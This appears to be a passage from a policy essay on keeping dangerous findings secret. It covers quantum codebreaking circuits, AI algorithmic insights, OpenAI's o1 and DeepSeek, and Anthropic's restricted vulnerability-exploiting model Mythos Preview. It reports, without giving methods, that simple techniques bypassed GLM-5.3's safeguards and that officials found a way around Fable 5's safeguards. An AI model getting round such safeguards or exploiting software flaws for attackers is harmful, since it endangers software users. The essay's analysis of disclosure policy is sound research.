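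He is probably right that silence would have kept the circuits secret for longer. The earlier paper had been available for months without anyone else publishing such circuits, and Schrottenloher had less reason to search it before Google's announcement. But people who are already looking can find a result independently, as academics did with all three of GCHQ's ideas, without knowing that GCHQ had them. Reducing the resources needed for quantum attacks is an equally obvious goal. Published estimates for breaking RSA with keys of the usual size fell from tens of millions of physical qubits several years ago to a million in 2025 and 100,000 by February 2026, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. With several groups competing to lower these figures, a laboratory that stayed silent might have kept its secret for a year or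 two longer, but probably not until everyone had changed their cryptography.

Silence would also have kept the estimate from defenders. If laboratories stop reporting their best results, the published figures give only a lower bound on what an attacker could do, and outsiders cannot tell how far those figures lag behind the unpublished work. Ivezic therefore advises companies to work to fixed deadlines instead of waiting for the next paper. This is sensible, but users who doubt that the threat is near may need a paper to persuade them.

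Aaronson has changed his mind about this more than once. *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, which he wrote before Google's announcement, compares estimates of the resources needed to break real codes with a calculation by the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. In March 1940 they worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and sent the answer only through military channels, although Frisch had published openly on fission a year earlier. Aaronson predicted that people who estimate the resources for codebreaking would also stop publishing at some point, and said that point might already have passed.

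The cryptographer Nadia Heninger disagreed. She told Aaronson that her field had debated the question for decades and firmly favoured publishing, often after a waiting period of about 90 days. Aaronson writes in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits* that her arguments moved him towards thinking that groups with better attacks should probably just disclose them. When he heard about Google's plan, he thought of Frisch and Peierls again, but security experts he respected again told him that "you publish".

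The comparison holds better for attackers than for defenders. Frisch and Peierls had a number that would mainly help someone build a bomb, and ordinary people could not have protected themselves by knowing it. Bitcoin users can use the equivalent number to judge how urgently they need to change their cryptography. Google at least tried to give users the number while keeping the method from attackers. Frisch and Peierls also worked in a country whose physicists had stopped publishing on fission when war broke out, whereas Google's competitors were still publishing.

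One of those competitors, Oratomic, published in full at almost the same time. The Californian company plans to build quantum computers out of individual atoms. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, 2026), its team estimated that such a machine with about 26,000 physical qubits could break elliptic-curve cryptography of the same strength in days. That would be too slow to intercept a Bitcoin payment, but the machine could be used to steal coins whose public keys had been visible for a long time. Ivezic reports that Oratomic said it published because withholding the work would have slowed the whole field, and because credible figures would give researchers, companies and governments something better than speculation to plan with.

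Oratomic's saving came mainly from better error correction, not from the circuits Google was hiding. An attacker who could build that kind of machine would therefore have gained a lot from Oratomic's paper even if Google's circuits had stayed secret.

Ivezic also worries that silence would help frauds. A company that claims to have broken a famous cipher usually has to produce a paper or lose credibility, but if people expect the best results to be secret, it can say the government won't let it publish. He suggests asking for a demonstration, such as a valid signature made with a key the company was never given. Like the equations in the sixteenth-century contests, this would prove the ability without revealing the method. Google could not have used such a test in March 2026, because its attack was designed for a computer it could not yet build.

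## Can an AI developer keep a technique to itself?

Google could keep its circuits secret, but the idea behind them was short enough for another specialist to recover from an earlier paper. AI developers have a similar problem. The model a developer sells access to is a file of learned numbers, called *weights*. The developer can keep that file on a few guarded servers while millions of people use the model without having a copy. But the developer's staff also know how they made the model, and that knowledge is much harder to keep secret.

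An *algorithmic insight* is a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems, such as a new way to arrange a network, clean the text a model learns from, or get better answers out of a finished model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), compares stealing an insight with stealing a model's weights. Stolen weights give a thief a single model that can be run at once, while a stolen insight can be used in every model the thief later builds, if they have the computers, data and engineers. The weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them, so a developer that wants to protect an insight has to protect the weights too.

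### What makes an insight hard to guard

The RAND team consulted 20 experts in AI and security, mainly through a workshop in May 2025. The first factor in their framework is the insight's size. A training system that takes tens of thousands of lines of code is hard to steal, but anyone can remember a trick that fits in two sentences. The second is how many people need the insight to do their jobs, and the third is where it is kept, since the same technique may exist in code, in design documents and in its inventors' heads. Finally, outsiders can sometimes detect a technique from the way a product behaves. A subtle change to training may not be visible, but anyone who uses a reasoning model can see that it reasons at length before answering.

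The team treats shelf life separately because it affects an insight's value rather than how easily the insight leaks. An insight loses its value when a better technique replaces it or someone else finds it, sometimes within a few weeks.

Big, complicated insights are the easiest to protect, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism at the heart of the *transformer*, the network design that nearly all language models use. The workshop's participants thought an insight like that could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The finding is a judgement based on well-known examples, not a measured correlation, and it could miss valuable techniques that were too complicated to leak and might still be secret. Even so, the transformer shows that a developer can't count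 on its best ideas being complicated enough to protect.

The framework has five levels of protection, each meant to withstand a more capable adversary. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice, such as giving staff access only to what they need. The third adds formal classification of information, separate networks and a programme for spotting disloyal or careless insiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the fourth and fifth to involve isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and communication. A company might need the government's help and years of preparation to reach those levels.

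At every level above the first, the main defence is to divide knowledge up so that few people have all of it. That can hurt the people who are supposed to benefit, as the German army's need-to-know rule seems to have hurt Bothe. Even perfect protection only stops theft and leaks. A competitor can still find the same thing independently, which is how GCHQ lost all three of its ideas. The RAND team leaves each developer to judge how soon that would happen.

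### How OpenAI lost the method behind o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced o1, a model that worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used large-scale *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. It also showed that o1 did better with more of this training and with more time to think. But it did not publish the training method. It showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage, and warned some who tried to extract the full text that they could lose access.

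DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later, on 20 November. It reported results comparable to o1's preview version on two mathematics tests and let users read all of the model's reasoning. On 20 January 2025 it released the full model, DeepSeek-R1, with downloadable weights and a paper describing its training. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a demanding American school mathematics contest, compared with 79.2 per cent for o1.

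OpenAI's announcement contained part of what DeepSeek needed. Any competitor could infer from it that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning worked, and that spending more on it would keep improving results. In Bostrom's terms, this was an idea hazard, and OpenAI could hardly have sold the product without creating it.

DeepSeek also built R1 on its own earlier work, using a reinforcement learning method for mathematics that it had published in February 2024, seven months before o1.

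DeepSeek still had to find out how to reward the model. OpenAI had published work in 2023 on grading each step of a solution, and many outsiders guessed that o1 searched through possible steps as a chess program does. DeepSeek reported that it had tried both approaches without success. It then described a simpler method that worked for an experimental model called R1-Zero, which was rewarded for correct final answers and for following the required format, and was given no worked examples of reasoning to imitate. The model's score on the same contest rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

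This looks like a case of independent rediscovery, although OpenAI's announcement had narrowed the range of ideas to try. Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, wrote a week later that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Moonshot, another Chinese company, published a similar method on the same day as DeepSeek, and neither method used search or step-by-step grading. This fits the pattern of multiple discovery that Merton described. However, OpenAI never published its own method, so outsiders have only Chen's word for how much it had in common with DeepSeek's.

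The day after Chen's remark, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had seen some evidence of *distillation*, which means training one model on another's output, and suspected DeepSeek. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to build competing models this way. The company did not publish its evidence. When *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek said that it had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that it had trained the underlying model on web pages, some of which contained text generated by OpenAI's models.

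Chen's remark and the accusation could both be true, because DeepSeek could have worked out the training method itself and still have started from a model that had been trained on a good deal of ChatGPT's writing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count distillation from reasoning models among the reasons for DeepSeek's success, but they don't name the models it drew on, and DeepSeek has described distilling from its own models. R1-Zero is the best evidence that copying was not essential, because it improved so much without examples of reasoning. However, it started from the same underlying model, so this evidence is not conclusive.

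OpenAI had a good reason to hide o1's reasoning text. DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a smaller model with 32 billion weights. The model scored 47 per cent on the mathematics contest after reinforcement learning, and 72.6 per cent after training on R1's written reasoning. A competitor with o1's full reasoning could have used it to train a model in the same way. DeepSeek left R1's reasoning visible, so anyone could do this with R1.

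OpenAI's method stayed secret for a little over four months after it was announced, until a comparable one was published. But OpenAI had the method before announcing it. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an OpenAI project that could solve some mathematical problems, and later reporting connected the project with o1. If that was the start, the method stayed secret for at least fourteen months, most of them before OpenAI told anyone what it could do. Much the same happened with Google's circuits.

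The four months helped OpenAI commercially, since it announced a stronger successor, o3, in December 2024, before R1 came out. But the delay would have been little use if the aim had been to keep the technique from a capable rival until a defence was ready.

It's also unclear whether there was a single technique to hide. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lists several changes that arrived within a few months of one another: more computing power spent on each answer, heavier use of reinforcement learning, and models that write out their reasoning. Epoch AI found that progress sped up at about that time on most of the measures it examined, but it can't cleanly separate each change's contribution.

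### Does progress depend on a few insights or many?

Keeping one decisive insight secret is a different problem from keeping fifty useful tricks secret. Researchers have tried to find out which case is more typical by estimating how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that it falls severalfold a year, and possibly tenfold or more. It also warns that "algorithmic progress", the usual name for this decline, includes gains from better data.

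Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that algorithmic improvements had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models to measure how much each one contributed, and these explained less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from other published results that innovations they had not tested might add another factor of ten, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

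They found much of the missing gain when they compared the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, with the older design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew as the models got bigger. Suppose that a model's avoidable error falls with computing power *C* as *C*^(−α) under the old design and as *C*^(−β) under the new one, where β is larger than α. To match the new design, the old one then needs more computing power by a factor proportional to

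*C*^(β/α − 1).

If β is 10 per cent larger than α, this factor doubles every time *C* grows a thousandfold. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from small experiments to models far larger than any they trained. They could then account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to the transformer.

On this account, one idea mattered more than all the others, and its inventors published it. If Google had kept it secret, outsiders might have had trouble recognising its value even if they had thought of it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes small training runs only 1.1 times as efficient but very large ones 4 times as efficient. A university group that tried it would see a gain of 10 per cent, perhaps within the noise of its experiment, and might well drop it. Only a few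 companies could do training runs large enough to show the fourfold gain.

Such a secret should last longer because so few others are able to search for it. But the companies and states that can run the test are the ones the developer most wants to keep the secret from.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large models and considers an extreme version of it, in which capability is

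*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*.

Here *C* is capability (not computing power, as above), *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used in training. Better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*, after which they are useless without more computing power. But the paper also offers another explanation for the pattern, which is that researchers may have found techniques that suit large models because their employers kept building larger ones. If so, a rival with less computing power might find techniques for small models that the leading companies have neglected. The leaders' secrets would then protect them less than Gundlach's result suggests.

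There is also good evidence that gains can come from many small insights. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the start-up made its pretraining more than ten times as efficient as that of the leading models with downloadable weights. (Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text.) The company began with a few big bets, but the gain came from "tens of changes" to the design, the training procedure and the data. It also found that many changes that help tiny models do nothing for big ones, which fits Gundlach's result.

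Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the contributions of data and model recipes to training efficiency. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text, then trained small models on combinations of them. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or a little under a doubling each year. That is much slower than most estimates for the industry, as one would expect if the largest gains appear only at large scale. Patel and Han think the data result may not hold for large models. They also point out that much research on model design served to make enormous training runs possible, which their measure does not capture. They could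 test only published work, so their results do not include any company's secrets.

The importance of data makes it easier for a developer to keep secrets, because a carefully filtered collection of trillions of words is a huge file that a company can protect much as it protects model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accordingly exclude raw datasets from their definition of an insight but include new methods of filtering them. A competitor could learn such a method, which may be simple enough to explain in a short conversation, but would still have to do the filtering.

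These studies don't really conflict. A change as large as the transformer may come once in a decade, while a company that gets ahead in an ordinary year probably does it with many smaller improvements. The first kind of lead disappears all at once, and the second gradually. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company is ten times as efficient as its rivals and that each of its secrets has a 20 per cent yearly rate of loss, the task force's guess for classified information. If the lead comes from one insight, the company has an 18 per cent chance of losing all of it within a year, and otherwise keeps all of it. If it comes from 30 equal improvements, each worth about 8 per cent, the company will typically lose five or six of them in the year and still be between six and seven times as efficient as its rivals. After five years it will be a little over twice as efficient.

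A developer with many small secrets loses less from a single leak, but some of them will almost certainly leak. The calculation favors the developer by assuming that the improvements leak separately, when an engineer who changes jobs may know a dozen of them. It also leaves out the improvements that rivals make themselves, and a competitor with 30 different tricks of its own does not need anyone else's.

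Many small insights are the worse case for someone worried about danger rather than profit, because no single one is important enough to justify the fourth or fifth level of protection. A developer that tried to guard all of them would have to hide most of its research.

### A published result without its cause

In November 2026 OpenAI published evidence of a large improvement in pretraining, and outsiders then tried to work out what caused it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how well the company's models predict text before any reinforcement learning.

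The measure is *log-perplexity*, also called pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to compute it. Give the model the start of a sentence and note the probability *p* that it assigns to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. Repeat this for all *N* pieces of the test text, and average the negative logarithms:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

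An unreleased OpenAI model had reached a score of 0.732, where lower is better, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). That score means the model gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 48 per cent on average (geometric mean).

OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the method used to fit the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

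Pachocki said OpenAI had published the figures, even though they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. He wanted developers to use the loss when they agree on limits to how fast they advance. The record did not establish what caused the drop, and two days later outsiders were still proposing explanations.

The most detailed explanation came from the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*. gw recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Many people also believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining during those two years. gw suggested that the company had fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements together, and then used computing power that it had been unable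 to use before. gw offered this as the default explanation until a better one appeared, not as established fact.

Brockman's remark gives information about timing but doesn't identify a technique. If gw is right, there may have been no single secret behind the drop. Either a breakthrough that OpenAI kept to itself or a much larger training run could have produced the same curve. Raschka wished for the same plot with training computation on the horizontal axis instead of the date. That would help distinguish these possibilities, but it would also give competitors more information.

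Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the drop was an artefact of the measurement. It also raises the possibility that OpenAI had not corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. The blog's author doubted that the acceleration was an artefact but noted that the test sample was small. Outsiders could check Google's proof but not this measurement, because the test text was OpenAI's private code.

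Competitors still learned something useful. Many people had thought that pretraining was running out of improvements, and OpenAI's curve showed that it was not. A similar hint led people to look for Google's circuits, but the leading AI companies probably needed less encouragement because they were already spending heavily on pretraining.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, replied within two weeks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's equivalent curve and remarked that companies rarely share such data. Techkoll reports that METR thought Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The companies used different test texts, so the two curves are not directly comparable. But if both companies' losses did fall faster, a secret known only to OpenAI is less likely to explain the whole change.

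The curve also leaves out much of what a competitor would want to know. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that o3 had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without o1's kind of reasoning. But o3 scored 149 on an index of overall capability and GPT-4o scored 127, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A rival who had seen only OpenAI's pretraining record in 2024 would have found almost no sign of the technique behind o1.

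## Can a dangerous AI capability be withheld once it is known to exist?

A developer whose model has a dangerous capability could hide the model, how it made the model, or the fact that the capability exists. OpenAI sold access to o1 but hid how the model was trained. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, but let only selected organisations use it.

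Hiding the training method probably did little to keep other companies from developing this capability. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, write that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to attack software, and that the ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision. If so, any company that kept making its models better at programming was likely to end up with the same ability, even without intending to or knowing Anthropic's method.

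In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications". It released larger versions in stages. Outsiders replicated the model within months, and OpenAI released the full version that November. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, cite a critic who called the decision either futile or a way of creating hype. They reply that a delay can make a substantial difference if it gives people time to build defences. That argument is stronger for software flaws than for machine-written text, because programmers can repair a flaw.

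### What Anthropic told the public

An attacker who has found a flaw in a program still needs an *exploit*, a way of using the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but rarely exploited them successfully. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

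Anthropic published these results on 7 April. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes that the company also released a 244-page report on a model it did not intend to sell to the public. But Anthropic withheld the details of more than 99 per cent of the flaws because nobody had repaired them yet. It promised to publish the documents behind certain flaws within 135 days of reporting each one to the people responsible for the software. The deadline for a flaw reported on 7 April would have been 20 August.

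In the meantime, Anthropic published commitments to these documents. It ran each one through a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short string of characters, and published the string. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can hash it and check that the strings match, which shows that the company already had it in April. This is much simpler than Google's zero-knowledge proof, which let readers verify that the hidden circuits worked. But it proves less, because Anthropic could have hashed a description of a flaw that didn't exist.

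The organisations with access made up Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could also use the model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations in June.

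### How long did the lead last?

According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic had expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities, but the first sign of one came after 23 days.

The evidence came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI had built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On 30 April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in 2 of 10 attempts.

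The gap between the two models was wider than this suggests, because the institute had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests and puts the version that Glasswing's partners received about seven months ahead of the earlier trend and GPT-5.5 about three. So OpenAI was perhaps four months of ordinary progress behind. These estimates are rough, since the range for Mythos Preview alone is 3 to 13 months.

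OpenAI also limited access to the capability in GPT-5.5, putting strict safeguards on the public version and offering a less restricted one only to vetted defenders. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are a bigger problem for secrecy because users can remove the safeguards, and developers cannot monitor those users or take the models back. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

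On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Z.ai planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. Its page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, says this capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company expanded the later stages of training. That fits Anthropic's account of how Mythos Preview acquired its skills.

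Anthropic's researchers concluded in September that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in showing that the free model is dangerous. But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives an outside estimate from the research group Epoch AI, which in October ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models and level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

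If those months count back from GLM-5.3's announcement, they lead to January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore have been somewhat weaker than that model. A clearer match came in November, when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Mythos 5, the slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview, on three new simulated attacks.

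| Event in 2026 | Date | Time since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 7 April | |
| AISI reports GPT-5.5's results | 30 April | 3 weeks |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards | 9 June | 9 weeks |
| Z.ai's two-week delay on GLM-5.3's weights is due to end | 28 August | under 5 months |
| Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | November | about 7 months |

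The capability was not generally available for five to seven months, depending on whether GLM-5.3 counts as a match. Anthropic's forecast was too optimistic about OpenAI but roughly right for models that anyone can download.

A steady lag still leaves defenders with an advantage. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If open-weight models are *L* months behind, the best closed models can complete tasks longer by a factor of

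2^(*L*/4.7).

A lag of four months gives a factor of 1.8, and seven months gives 2.8. Defenders with early access could therefore stay two or three times ahead as long as both kinds of model improve at the same rate. But each capability reaches attackers within months, often at a lower price. AISI paid about $85 per simulated attack with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and estimated $46 for GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that came closest to them.

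### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many patches as usual.

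Progress was slower in open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 possible serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were serious. By then Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

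If those 75 repairs took the 45 days since the announcement and maintainers continued at the same pace, the remaining 455 would take another nine months, until February 2027, but anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro by November. The real pace was probably faster, because Anthropic expected many more repairs before its 90-day deadlines and was probably missing some that maintainers had made quietly. But Anthropic still had another 827 confirmed flaws to report. The security company VulnCheck points out that the longer a report takes, the more likely someone else has already discovered the flaw.

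Repairing a flaw can also reveal it. Open-source developers often publish the repaired code before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the change and work out what the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October study in which GLM-5.3 did this for six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need to deliver updates faster as well as find more flaws.

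In October so many critical flaws became public that people began calling it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. Emergency responders were under strain, but Lambert thinks this may mean the system is working, with more people trying to repair the internet. We can't tell how much worse October would have been without Glasswing, since nobody can count the attacks that earlier repairs prevented.

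### When there is nobody to protect

Anthropic took a different approach to HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist forgery by quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard, but nobody had put it into use. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* describes the attack, which Mythos Preview found while working with one researcher.

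Publishing the attack did very little harm because nobody was using the method yet and no equipment had to be replaced. Keeping it secret could have done more harm, since engineers might have kept preparing to adopt a weak method. Google's circuits were a harder case because millions of people already rely on the cryptography those circuits would break.

### Restricted biology models

Companies have also begun to restrict access to models that are good at biology. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) describes a TIME article that discusses GPT-Rosalind alongside Claude Mythos as restricted models and raises the question of who should govern access to such models.

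A six-month head start helps less in biology than in software, because there is no quick fix for a new pathogen. A biology model might therefore have to stay restricted for years. The committee that gives vetted scientists access to the DNA-screening data can restrict it for that long, but an AI developer has competitors who may release an equivalent model sooner.

It is also unclear how far behind those competitors are. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other capabilities. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it used for comparison, but this doesn't measure how good the model's answers are.

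### Can outsiders believe the claims?

Secrecy made Anthropic's claims hard to check. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the project a "fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. He complains that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

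Schneier may be right about finding flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws publicly recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, but Glasswing had also paid for a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than its predecessors.

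The evidence that the model is skilled at exploiting flaws is much stronger, because some of it comes from tests that Anthropic did not run. AISI could measure this skill without publishing any flaws in real software. But its simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results do not show that the model could break into a well-protected company. Outside testing is still a better answer to Schneier than the hashes, which can't be used to verify a flaw until Anthropic releases the hashed document.

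### Did the announcement help attackers?

Anthropic may also have created an attention hazard by advertising what its model could do. The announcement cannot have prompted OpenAI to build GPT-5.5, which was ready within weeks. It could have influenced GLM-5.3, since Z.ai had four months to react, but Z.ai was already trying to build better programming models and says the hacking ability surprised it.

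Anthropic would also have struggled to stay completely silent while running Glasswing, because it needed dozens of organisations to use the model, and a sudden surge in repairs would have made outsiders curious. Organisations without access also needed a warning. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, told organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks.

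Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that the capability can no longer be withheld because open-weight models have nearly caught up with Mythos. Uren is right that it can't be kept secret permanently, though Anthropic never claimed it could be. The argument is less convincing against a delay of a few months, because Mozilla alone repaired hundreds of flaws in that time.

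### Who should get access?

The hardest objection to answer seems to be that a private company decided who could protect themselves first. Whittlestone and Ovadya warned in 2019 that less openness could give a few wealthy groups disproportionate control over AI. Glasswing's partners make software that billions of people use, so many people benefit when they fix it. But a hospital or a foreign electric company could not use the model to check its own software.

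Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest that established institutions should govern such decisions, so that laboratories can't use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep their advances to themselves. Anthropic has said that an independent body might be best placed to do this work in the medium term. In October it opened a larger programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. Letting people apply is fairer than inviting them, but Anthropic still runs the programme.

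The US government's one attempt to take over the decision went badly. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which used the Mythos model but had safeguards meant to block the model's hacking skills. Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it saw no other way to comply. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

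The letter, like the secrecy order George Davida received in 1978, did not explain the specific danger. Officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

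Two weeks after the order, the government let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reports. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 ended on 30 June. The shutdown had taken the models away from defenders as well as attackers, while GPT-5.5 remained available. Some critics blamed Anthropic for the shutdown. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, said a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it eventually.

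At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause has no fixed end date and applies only to Anthropic's models. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights that same month, and AISI points out that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

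## Would hiding AI findings mean restricting AI research as a whole?

A developer that hides an AI technique can't stop its competitors from looking for it, just as Anthropic can pause its own releases but not Moonshot's. Gidney found that keeping one secret meant keeping others, which could eventually close a field. Some writers think AI developers can stop well short of that by keeping a few important insights secret. Others want governments to halt much of the research, and others think it is safer to publish.

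### Guarding only the important insights

In a 2017 analysis for the journal *Global Policy*, Bostrom expected openness in AI development to do mostly good in the short term. He worried about a later period, when several groups might be close to building very advanced AI. If they all have the same techniques, none is far ahead, and a group that stops to make its system safer may be overtaken. Secrecy about techniques could give the leader time to be careful. He thought developers should probably be open about their safety methods and goals in any case.

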